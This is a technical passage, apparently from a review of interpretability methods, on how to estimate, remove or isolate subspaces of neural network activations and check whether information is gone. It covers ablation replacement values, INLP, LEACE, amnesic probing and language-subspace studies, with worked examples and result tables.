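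Redundancy is a more serious problem for any test that removes one unit at a time, because units that duplicate each other can all look unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised this objection to the earlier method and instead changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. Penalising it in a ResNet trained on a reduced version of ImageNet lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity twentyfold lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the networks had moved the selectivity onto combinations of units, but even the most selective combination they could find became less selective as the penalty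 grew.

These experiments show that a network can learn the task without highly selective units. Zhou and colleagues tested whether an ordinary trained network uses the selective units it has, which is a separate question, so both results can be true.

The importance of selective units also depends on the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet-50 through training on ImageNet. In the fully trained network, removing selective units from the early and middle layers did less harm than removing random ones, but in the last block of layers it did more. Removing selective units from most of the earlier layers hurt accuracy more in the first epochs (passes through the training data) than later. Suppressing selectivity in those layers from the start damaged the final network, but suppressing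 it after the first epoch made little difference. The selective units in early layers may therefore be left over from a stage of training when they mattered.

Recent studies have tested other kinds of network, mostly comparing chosen groups of units with random ones. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that zeroing neurons specific to certain classes affected those classes more than zeroing random neurons did. In a small language model, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) zeroed 2,672 neurons that had counterparts in another model. This did far more damage than zeroing the same number of other neurons, drawn in the same proportions from each layer to avoid the pooling problem.

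Redundancy can still hide neurons' importance even when researchers remove dozens of them. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected 53 to 92 of a language model's 9,216 neurons for their value in detecting machine-written text, and replaced each one's activation with its mean. On text from five of six generators, this lowered the accuracy of a probe reading all the neurons by at most 0.11 percentage points, hardly more than replacing random neurons did. On text from the sixth, accuracy fell by about 1 point. But when the researchers instead patched in activations from other real inputs, they found evidence that the probe depended partly on the selected neurons.

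## Choosing a subspace and removing it

The image-classifier studies could remove units without estimating them first, because a network's architecture supplies its units. Researchers who remove a subspace must first estimate it from data, then choose what value to put in its place and at which layers and tokens to do so. A poor choice at any of these steps can create or hide damage for reasons unrelated to the property under study.

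### Estimating the subspace

The simplest estimate of the subspace is a single direction, the difference of means. A researcher averages activations separately for inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. This method assumes that the property has two values and that nothing else differs systematically between the groups. If the inputs with the property are also longer, the direction will partly encode length.

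Jalal-Kamali used this method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026). When this language model gets a mildly awkward request, such as one for a message with an unkind premise, it sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering. It "derailed" like this on 42 of 100 requests. Jalal-Kamali fitted one direction to half of the requests and a second to the other half. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.82. Directions fitted with a ridge-regularised alternative had a similarity of only 0.29, although they separated derailed requests from the rest about as well. With 8,192 coordinates and 50 examples, many different directions can separate the groups, so good separation is weak evidence that a direction is the right one to remove. Refitting the direction on other data is an easy additional check.

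A property with many values usually needs more than one direction. To find them, one can average the activations for each value and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the averages, which gives the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most. With only two values, this gives the difference of means again. Averaging cancels variation unrelated to the property, as long as that variation is spread evenly over the values. PCA on the raw activations instead picks the directions with the most variance, whatever they encode. The difference of means and PCA on the averages both miss a property that changes how activations spread without moving their mean.

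To use distributed alignment search, the researcher writes down a small, hypothesized causal model of the computation and chooses a variable in it to look for. The method then learns a rotation of activation space. It swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between runs on two inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the output matches what the causal model predicts for a swap of that variable. Those coordinates span the subspace, and the researcher usually fixes their number beforehand. Because training selects for an effect on the output, the subspace needs testing on new pairs of inputs. Even if it passes, the swap may work through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

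Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, object that this approach requires people to anticipate the mechanism. Anthropic's line-break study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, shows how that can fail. The researchers first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the position in the line and the line's width. A sparse dictionary of features, learned without labels, helped them find the right variables.

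Researchers can also choose directions by how much damage their removal does. Belrose and colleagues did this with a "tuned lens", a trained map that turns a middle layer's activation directly into a prediction of the next token. They searched for the direction whose mean ablation changed the lens's output most, measured by KL divergence, then for the most damaging direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the language model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Choosing directions on the lens and testing them on the model is better than using the model for both, because a search for maximum damage to the model is bound to find directions that damage it. The method doesn't show what the directions encode.

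Huang and Hahn's own method, neighbour distance minimisation, uses neither labels nor outputs. It divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces, chosen so that activations lie close to their neighbours within each subspace. This relies on many features excluding one another. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot also be "a". Suppose a three-dimensional space has three such features in the horizontal plane and two along the vertical axis, and each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. A division that pairs the vertical axis with a horizontal one mixes the groups, so the activations spread over a whole plane and lie farther apart.

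The method learns a rotation that minimizes the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour, measured within each subspace. It begins with small subspaces of equal size. During training, it estimates the mutual information between pairs of subspaces (how much one's content reveals about the other's) and merges pairs above a threshold. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. The method assumes that features within a group exclude one another, that groups are independent, and that the network keeps the groups at right angles.

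Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information that earlier work had located in the model. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to measure whether the effect was spread evenly across subspaces (0) or concentrated in a few (near 1). Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse autoencoder features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA variants and 0.21 for a random rotation. The 0.71 comes from the settings that did best on these same tests, so it is probably somewhat too high.

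The subspaces are also large. The merging starts from at least 32 dimensions, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the subspace that seemed mainly responsible for retrieving stored facts had 256 of the 1,536 available. Removing that many dimensions is likely to remove other information too, so the method is more useful for finding candidates than for deciding exactly what to remove.

### Choosing the rank

Removing a subspace of too low a rank leaves part of the property behind, while too high a rank destroys unrelated content. A good linear fit can suggest far too low a rank. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts how many characters the current line has so far with an R² of 0.985, yet the average activations for the different counts trace a twisting curve through about six dimensions. Removing only the regression's single direction would leave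 most of that curve in place, and later layers could still use it.

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance among the averages. Anthropic's researchers used a threshold of 95 percent and kept six components. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models and found that three components explained 97.1 percent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, a fourth component raised the share from 93.9 to 97.6 percent, so T-Tech kept four. In GPT-2, three components explained only 78.8 percent, and there was no clear cutoff. The number of components kept for one model is therefore only a starting guess for another.

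In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a statistical criterion to choose the subspace. Their models read a few pairs of definitions and words, then had to name the word for a new definition. The method finds combinations of coordinates that agree across the middle and late layers, and a permutation test limits the rank to the number of combinations that agree more than expected by chance. They also tried other ranks. The procedure favours content that has high variance and persists across layers, so it can overlook information that is faint or specific to one layer.

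None of these rules measures whether the network uses a component. A more direct approach is to remove the top component, then the top two, and so on, each time comparing the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same rank. There is little reason to continue once removing further components adds no more damage than removing random ones.

### Choosing the replacement value

All the standard removals follow one formula:

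h′ = h − P(h − m)

Here m is the replacement, and only the part of it inside the subspace has any effect. The table uses the earlier activation h = (2, 1, 2) and direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). We assume that the average input has a component of 3.5 along u, that another input has a component of 5, and that a search has found 3 to be the least damaging constant.

| Replacement | Component along u | h′ |
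|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (2, 1, 2) |
| Zero | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 2) |
| Mean | 3.5 | (2.9, 2.2, 2) |
| Resample | 5 | (3.8, 3.4, 2) |
| Learned constant | 3 | (2.6, 1.8, 2) |

Setting a component to zero is easy, but the result is often hard to interpret. Zeroing a large constant offset, the problem that led Belrose and colleagues to use the mean, can look like the loss of a specific piece of information. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x + b − 50), where x is 0 or 1 depending on the input and b is the component along u, which always equals 50. The unit's output is x. Setting b to zero makes the output 0 on every input, so the network loses x, even though x was never stored along u. Setting b to its mean correctly changes nothing, since b carried no information. It helps to compute the mean and standard deviation of the activations along a direction before removing it. If the mean is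 many times the standard deviation, damage from zeroing is weak evidence that the direction carried information.

One problem with using the mean is that it depends on the dataset. If the dataset covers only prompts for one task, anything those prompts have in common stays in the mean, so the removal tests only what distinguishes them from each other. Another problem is that the mean may not resemble any of the values averaged. For example, the centre of a ring is not on the ring, and the mean over a curve like the one for character counts is probably not on the curve either.

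Resampling avoids this by using values that the network has produced, but its results are noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of a language model's attention layers with those from 15 other prompts. On average this reduced the replaced layer's direct effect on the top answer to about zero, but the effect varied substantially between replacement prompts, so a single draw is not enough. The values for all the directions in a subspace should also come from the same draw, because values from different inputs may form a combination that never occurs.

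Resampling a value also adds false information, which a removal should not do. Li and Janson call this harm "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of information about the input. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one, or the false information may contradict the rest of the activation. For example, if a line has 42 characters and the replacement value comes from a line with 12, the network loses the correct count and receives a wrong one.

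Their remedy, published in 2024, is optimal ablation. It replaces a component with the constant a* that keeps the network's outputs as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output when the component is set to a, and L is the loss. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, which cannot be less than the damage from the best one. The extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing. Li and Janson search for the best constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

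On the name-completion task in GPT-2-small, replacing a component's output with the best constant (optimal ablation) did far less damage than replacing it with zero or the mean. For the typical component, it also did only 17.7 percent as much damage as resampling. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes its values from a copy of the prompt with different names and which they consider the best earlier measure when such copies are possible. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero. The choice of replacement therefore affected both which components looked important and how important they looked.

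The learned constant must be fitted and tested on separate data, and it applies only to the task and loss used to fit it. It may also be far from the values the network normally produces. Fitting a constant is not standard practice either, and Anthropic's 2025 study and the 2026 studies by Jalal-Kamali and by Xu and colleagues all set the component to zero. The mean is a reasonable default, and also reporting the result for zero shows how much the outcome depends on the constant. If the two results differ widely, fitting a constant is worthwhile. However, no constant can correct for a badly estimated subspace, and some erasure methods choose the projection itself to guarantee that no linear probe can recover the property.

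### Choosing the layers and tokens

Removing a component from the residual stream at one layer guarantees only that it is absent at that point. The property it represents may also be encoded in other directions or at other token positions, and any later attention module or MLP can use those copies to write the component back.

For this reason, Jalal-Kamali took the direction from layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers of the Llama model. Each half of the requests was used once for fitting and once for testing. A panel of language models judged the responses. The table shows how many of the 50 test requests derailed.

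| Test half | No removal | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first half, 14 requests stopped derailing and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. Removing the random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each half, so it affected the output but not this behaviour. The comparison would be stronger with more than one random direction per half, and with random directions that account for as much of the activation as the fitted one. Some requests still derailed after the fitted direction was removed, so the model can derail without it.

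Jalal-Kamali also tried adding and subtracting the direction at layer 40, at half and full strength, and judged the results in the same way. With neither change, 40 percent of the test requests derailed. Adding a vector about as long as the typical activation raised the rate to 86 percent, and subtracting the same vector lowered it to zero. Subtraction lowered the rate further than removal did, which is possible because it can move an activation's component along the direction past zero, to values that make an answer more likely.

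Removing a direction at every layer assumes that it means the same thing throughout the network, but Xu and colleagues found that the directions spanning their shared subspace shifted gradually from layer to layer. Far from layer 40, the projection may therefore delete something else. Removal at every layer tests whether the behaviour can survive without the direction, but it does not show where the network uses it. Removing the subspace at one layer at a time, with a fresh estimate for each layer, tests whether later computation needs what the subspace holds at that point, although later layers may restore the component and hide part of the effect.

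The best place for a single removal is after the network has computed the property and before later layers have used it. Probes can narrow the search, although a property can stay readable long after the network has finished using it. In Jalal-Kamali's study, a probe at layers 36 to 76 predicted whether the model was about to derail with 83 to 87 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removal at layer 40, early in that range, would leave half of the network to act on the change. T-Tech found that position in the line was easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 18 in Gemma-3-4B, so the layer has to be found again for each model.

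The choice of tokens also matters, because attention can copy the information from a token the researcher left unchanged. Xu and colleagues intervened only on the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Belrose and colleagues applied mean ablation to all tokens of a text at once, but resampled one token at a time. To test whether the network needs the information at all, rather than only at one token, a researcher has to remove the subspace at every token that might hold the information.

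### A worked case: counting characters

Anthropic's line-break study applied these steps to a property that is easy to define. A model continuing text with fixed-width lines has to decide when to start a new line. To do this correctly, it needs the number of characters since the last break, the line width and the length of the next word, but the tokens it receives are not labelled with their lengths.

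The researchers took ordinary prose, deleted its line breaks and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream after layer 2. PCA on these 150 averages gave the six-dimensional subspace described above.

They set the top k components to zero at a single early layer and did the same with a random subspace of rank k. They measured the rise in loss separately for tokens that precede a line break and for all others, because the effect was large only before line breaks. Tokens average about four characters, so at a width of 150 characters only about one token in 38 is a line break, and averaging over all tokens would have reduced the measured effect almost to nothing.

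The lack of a large effect on other tokens also makes two weaknesses of the design less of a concern. First, PCA subtracts the overall average before finding directions, but zeroing the subspace also removes the average's component there, so some of the damage could come from losing that offset. Second, other features may share the same six dimensions. Either problem would probably have raised the loss on ordinary words too. The researchers add that sharing is less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other content.

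The removal still leaves open what the subspace contains. It could hold the line's width, for example, and the model would also need that to place a break. To test for the count itself, the researchers edited it:

h′ = h + P(μ_c − μ_42)

Here μ_42 is the average activation for a count of 42, the true count at the end of the test prompt, and μ_c is the average for another count c. Unlike removing the subspace, this edit keeps whatever distinguishes the token from others with the same count, and it moves the activation along the curve of real counts instead of off it.

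The prompt's lines were 50 characters wide and the next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight were left, so the correct next token was a line break. The unedited model gave it a probability of 79 percent. If the model uses the count, changing it to 40 or below should make room for the word. The researchers tried a range of values for the count c at three adjacent early layers, and this did change the model's choice. They edited the last two tokens together, keeping their counts six characters apart so that the two stayed consistent.

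They repeated both experiments on the number of characters remaining in the line, which the model computes later. Two dimensions captured 92 percent of its variance. As before, removing them had a large effect only before line breaks, and editing them changed the prediction. Finding the same pattern at two stages of one computation makes a chance result less likely. However, the edits used a single prompt, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how reliably it works across texts.

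Removing a subspace in this way makes sense only in a model that can do the task. T-Tech found that the GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7 percent of line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent correctly. Removing a count subspace from GPT-2 could do little harm, whatever the subspace held, because the models already get most line breaks wrong.

### Keeping only the subspace

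Isolation reverses the removal. It keeps the activation's component in the subspace and overwrites everything else:

h′ = m + P(h − m)

When m is zero, this is Ph. Removal tests whether the network can work without the subspace, while isolation tests whether the subspace is enough by itself. The ski-resort experiment isolated units by keeping the 20 that mattered most and removing the other 492.

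Xu and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3.1 70B, which named the right word for a definition 88 percent of the time after seeing 24 examples. Removing the subspace did the most damage around layers 44–45 and 77–78, where the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1. If the logarithms are natural, the word lost at least 63 percent of its probability. Removing a random subspace of equal rank did much less damage. Isolating the subspace left performance close to normal at most layers and hurt it only in the last few.

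So the subspace held nearly everything the prediction needed, but the model did not fail completely without it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to partial redundancy or compensation. Removal also did less damage as the number of examples in the prompt grew, while isolation preserved performance deeper into the network. The isolation results suggest that the subspace remained sufficient and that the model had gained other ways to reach the answer. A researcher who ran only the removal experiment might have concluded instead that the subspace mattered less when the prompt had more examples.

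Isolation is a drastic intervention, so failure is hard to interpret. The discarded part may have held information about the answer, or only offsets and other constant content that later layers rely on. Setting m to the mean instead of zero would keep the constant content. Success is more informative, but it depends on which tokens are modified and on the subspace's rank, since a large enough subspace will preserve whatever the activation encodes. Xu and colleagues stripped only the last token's activation, and at all but the final layers, later attention modules could still read the definition and examples from the rest of the prompt. The subspace was therefore sufficient only in combination with the information still available from other tokens.

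## Checking whether the information is gone

A property can remain readable from an activation after a researcher removes the subspace named for it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found an example in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. They labelled 15,000 words as leaning male or female by measuring each vector's component along the difference between "he" and "she". They then removed ten directions, each the difference between the vectors of a gendered pair such as "woman" and "man", including the "she" and "he" direction that defined the labels. A linear classifier could still separate the two groups with 80.7 percent accuracy, because it can use other parts of the vectors that vary along with the removed direction.

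### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers can check edited activations with a probe in two ways. They can train the probe on the original activations and test it on edited ones (a frozen probe), or train it on some edited activations and test it on others (a retrained probe).

Suppose an activation has two units, and a property has two equally common values. The units average (1, 1) for one value and (−1, −1) for the other. Around these averages, the units vary independently and normally, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1. Because the second unit varies less, the best linear probe gives it four times the weight of the first, so the probe's direction is (1, 4).

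| Edit | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Remove the probe's direction, (1, 4) | 50% | 65% |
| Remove the difference of means, (1, 1) | 50% | 50% |

Removing the probe's own direction always makes the frozen probe useless, because it then gives every input the same score. But the two averages still differ along the remaining direction, and the retrained probe uses that difference.

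The later layers of a network resemble a frozen probe in that both were fitted to unedited activations. For this reason, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that edits should be checked with probes trained on unedited activations. They want to test whether the model already uses the property, not whether it could be retrained to do so. However, the later layers may use different directions from the researcher's probe. A frozen probe's failure shows only that one readout has stopped working, while retraining a linear probe searches over all linear readouts.

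Canby and colleagues checked their edits with a different probe from the ones that guided them. They tried to remove the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural) from the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They scored each edit from 0, where the checking probe still assigns all the probability to one answer, to 1, where it assigns both answers equal probability. Two removal methods scored only 0.33 and 0.30. But no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the edited activations were unlike any in the probe's training data. The probe's confidence may reflect leftover information or an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar input, and retraining the probe would help to tell which.

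### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues built repeated retraining into the removal itself. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

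Ten rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 54.4 percent, compared with 80.7 percent after removing the ten hand-picked directions. Running 35 rounds lowered accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender from the edited vectors 85 percent of the time. INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. The layers after an edit in a real network are not linear, so they may still be able to use what remains.

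INLP can also remove too much. In the two-unit example, the first round removes the direction (1, 4) and the second removes the only direction left, so nothing of the activation remains. Projecting out the difference of means would have hidden the property from linear probes in one step and kept the other direction.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They first checked that a linear probe could detect the property. They then removed the property, ran the rest of the model and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Finally, they attached the property's correct value to each edited activation and retrained the output layer, to test whether restoring the property alone would recover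 the lost accuracy.

The table gives results for the last layer, with the word itself visible in the input. Without any edit, BERT predicted the word 94 percent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common value) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
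| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries with accuracy well above chance, but removing the boundaries did no harm, so BERT does not seem to need them at the point of removal. It may use them earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed the boundaries from single layers, the most damage came from removal around layers 5 to 7. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

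The fall to 7.1 percent for syntactic relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. A further check is to add the correct labels to the edited activations and see whether accuracy recovers. Adding them to unedited activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery would reach about 97 or 98 percent. With the edited activations, accuracy returned to 97.3 percent for coarse parts of speech but only to 92.7 percent for fine ones and 73.8 percent for syntactic relations. INLP must have removed a good deal of other information along with the syntactic relations.

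Information can also return after a successful removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes trained on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Retraining probes on later layers as well as the edited one is therefore worthwhile.

### LEACE

INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights poorly indicate which directions must be removed. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The averages are equal exactly when every unit has zero covariance with the property.

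One direction of the proof uses convexity. For any linear classifier and any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing each activation with the average of all activations that share its value of the property cannot raise the expected loss. If these averages are all equal, the classifier gets the same input for every example after the replacement, so it can do no better than a constant guess. Its loss on the original activations is at least as high, so it can do no better there either.

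Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit, plus a constant, that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean μ, then multiplies by W to "whiten" the activations, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance in every direction. The matrix Q keeps only the whitened directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from h erases the property. All the matrices are computed directly from covariances, so no classifier needs training. Erasing a property with k values removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

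In the two-unit example, LEACE computes (h1 + 4h2)/5, which is the best probe's score up to scale, and subtracts it from both units. The average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for projecting out the difference of means and 7 for the two rounds of INLP. LEACE changes the activations less because it uses the correlations between units to estimate how much of each activation is due to the property. An ordinary projection removes the whole component along the difference of means, including variation unrelated to the property.

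The most obvious limit of this guarantee is that it doesn't cover nonlinear readers. Suppose a unit is always 0 for one value of the property, and +1 or −1 equally often for the other. The unit averages 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves it alone, but squaring it reveals the property perfectly. An MLP in the next layer could do something similar. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a property from every nonlinear reader without destroying other content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

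The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear probe fitted to the same data will perform at chance by construction, so its failure is no evidence about new inputs. They also show that a property can be undetectable across the whole dataset but still detectable within subgroups. They erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays, but could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis.

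For example, suppose z and w are each +1 or −1 and agree on 90 percent of inputs, and a unit's value is z − 1.25w. The unit's average is 0 for both values of z, so a linear probe on it learns nothing about z. But when w is +1, the unit is −0.25 if z is +1 and −2.25 if z is −1. A later layer that receives w from another token could add 1.25w and recover z exactly.

He and colleagues prove that when two binary properties are associated, any edit that makes one undetectable by linear probes, both overall and within each value of the other, also removes every linear trace of the other. In a removal experiment, even the smallest linear edit that erases one property can therefore remove part of another that tends to occur with it.

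Nonlinear erasure methods exist, but their guarantees are weaker in practice. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder whose output should be independent of the property, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from that output plus the property's value. They prove that erasure is complete if the output is fully independent of the property and the decoder rebuilds the activation perfectly, but finite training does not ensure this. On BERT representations of biographies, a classifier trained afterwards predicted gender correctly only about 56 percent of the time, roughly chance, while another still predicted profession correctly about 74 percent of the time. The encoder's output is a new representation that BERT's later layers cannot use, so the method suits stored representations better than experiments inside a running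 network.

### The choice of eraser changes the answer

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment on coarse parts of speech, editing one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the activations by 360, yet part of speech could still be predicted from them better than by guessing. LEACE reduced the rank by 17. INLP harmed BERT most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods would lead to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech.

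They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. They fitted each layer's edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits, because an edit fitted to the intact model could miss information in the altered one. In LLaMA 7B, the erasure raised loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of equal rank left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the averages, but ignores correlations between units, raised loss to 3.24. Both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, so most of the damage from the older one probably came from removing other information.

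Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared three erasers on the original BERT task. One of them, mean projection, was proposed by Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For each value of the property, it finds the direction from the average of all other activations to the average for that value, then projects out all these directions at once. Word accuracy was 94.1 percent before removal, and the table shows it after each removal.

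| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties. This reversed the 2020 result for fine parts of speech. INLP depends on random starting weights, and it needed 765 directions this time, up from 585 in 2020. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45. Removing that many random directions left accuracy at 93.7 percent or higher, so the smaller losses from these two methods are much better evidence that the model uses the properties. Attaching the correct labels afterwards also brought accuracy to almost 97 percent for all three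 properties.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report one run on one small model, but the differences are large. They recommend starting with mean projection because it is simple, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts.

### Language subspaces in four models

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether removing a "language subspace" removes information about language. Earlier researchers had tried to improve mathematical reasoning in many languages by suppressing such a subspace in a model's middle layers and amplifying it near the output. They thought that differences between languages interfere with a shared reasoning process.

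Punglia and colleagues studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. They estimated the subspaces from 7,500 problems in the MATH dataset, each in eleven languages, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. One method, Mean-SVD, works much like PCA on the average activation for each language, so with eleven languages it can find at most ten directions. The other method, DiffPCA, subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, scales the differences to equal length and applies PCA, so it can find more than ten.

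They first measured how much of the effect of translation each subspace captured. They took the difference between the activations for two versions of the same problem and computed the share of its squared length that lay inside the subspace. With ten directions, this share was lowest 51 to 67 percent of the way through the network, depending on the model. At that depth, on a separate set of 250 MGSM problems, Mean-SVD captured 24 to 45 percent and DiffPCA 30 to 46 percent, so more than half of the difference lay outside each subspace. The shares were higher on held-out MATH problems and exceeded half in Qwen3. On MGSM, ordinary PCA, which uses no language labels, captured more than Mean-SVD in two models, so much of what the subspaces captured was high-variance activity.

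Next, they projected out each subspace and trained probes to identify which of the eleven languages a prompt was in. They kept all translations of a problem in the same split, so that no probe was trained on a test problem in any language. Before the edit, every probe was 100 percent accurate. The table shows accuracy on MGSM after removing ten directions from one middle layer of each model.

| Model | Frozen, Mean-SVD | Frozen, DiffPCA | Frozen, ordinary PCA | Retrained, all three |
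|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Across every layer, rank and strength tested, the accuracy of retrained probes never fell below 99.7 percent. With shuffled labels, it was about 9 percent, so the probes were not just fitting noise. A researcher who used only frozen probes would have concluded that the edit had removed most language information from three of the models. Removing ordinary PCA directions was about as disruptive to the frozen probes, so their results were not specific to language either.

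The theorem behind LEACE helps explain why the retrained probes succeeded. Ten Mean-SVD directions span all the differences between the eleven language averages on the MATH problems. Removing them makes those averages equal, so no linear probe could beat a constant guess on the activations used to fit the directions. Punglia and colleagues tested on MGSM, where the averages evidently also differ in other directions. The edit therefore failed to carry over from MATH to MGSM, which is the risk that He and colleagues describe. A probe can succeed with only a small leftover difference, because its accuracy depends on the size of the difference relative to the spread of the activations around their averages.

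Punglia and colleagues then tried 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5-7B while it solved the MGSM problems. These versions suppressed or amplified part of the subspace instead of removing it completely. They measured accuracy and checked whether the model replied in the language of the problem.

| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
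| Mean-SVD, ten directions, half dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Mean-SVD, one direction, full dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

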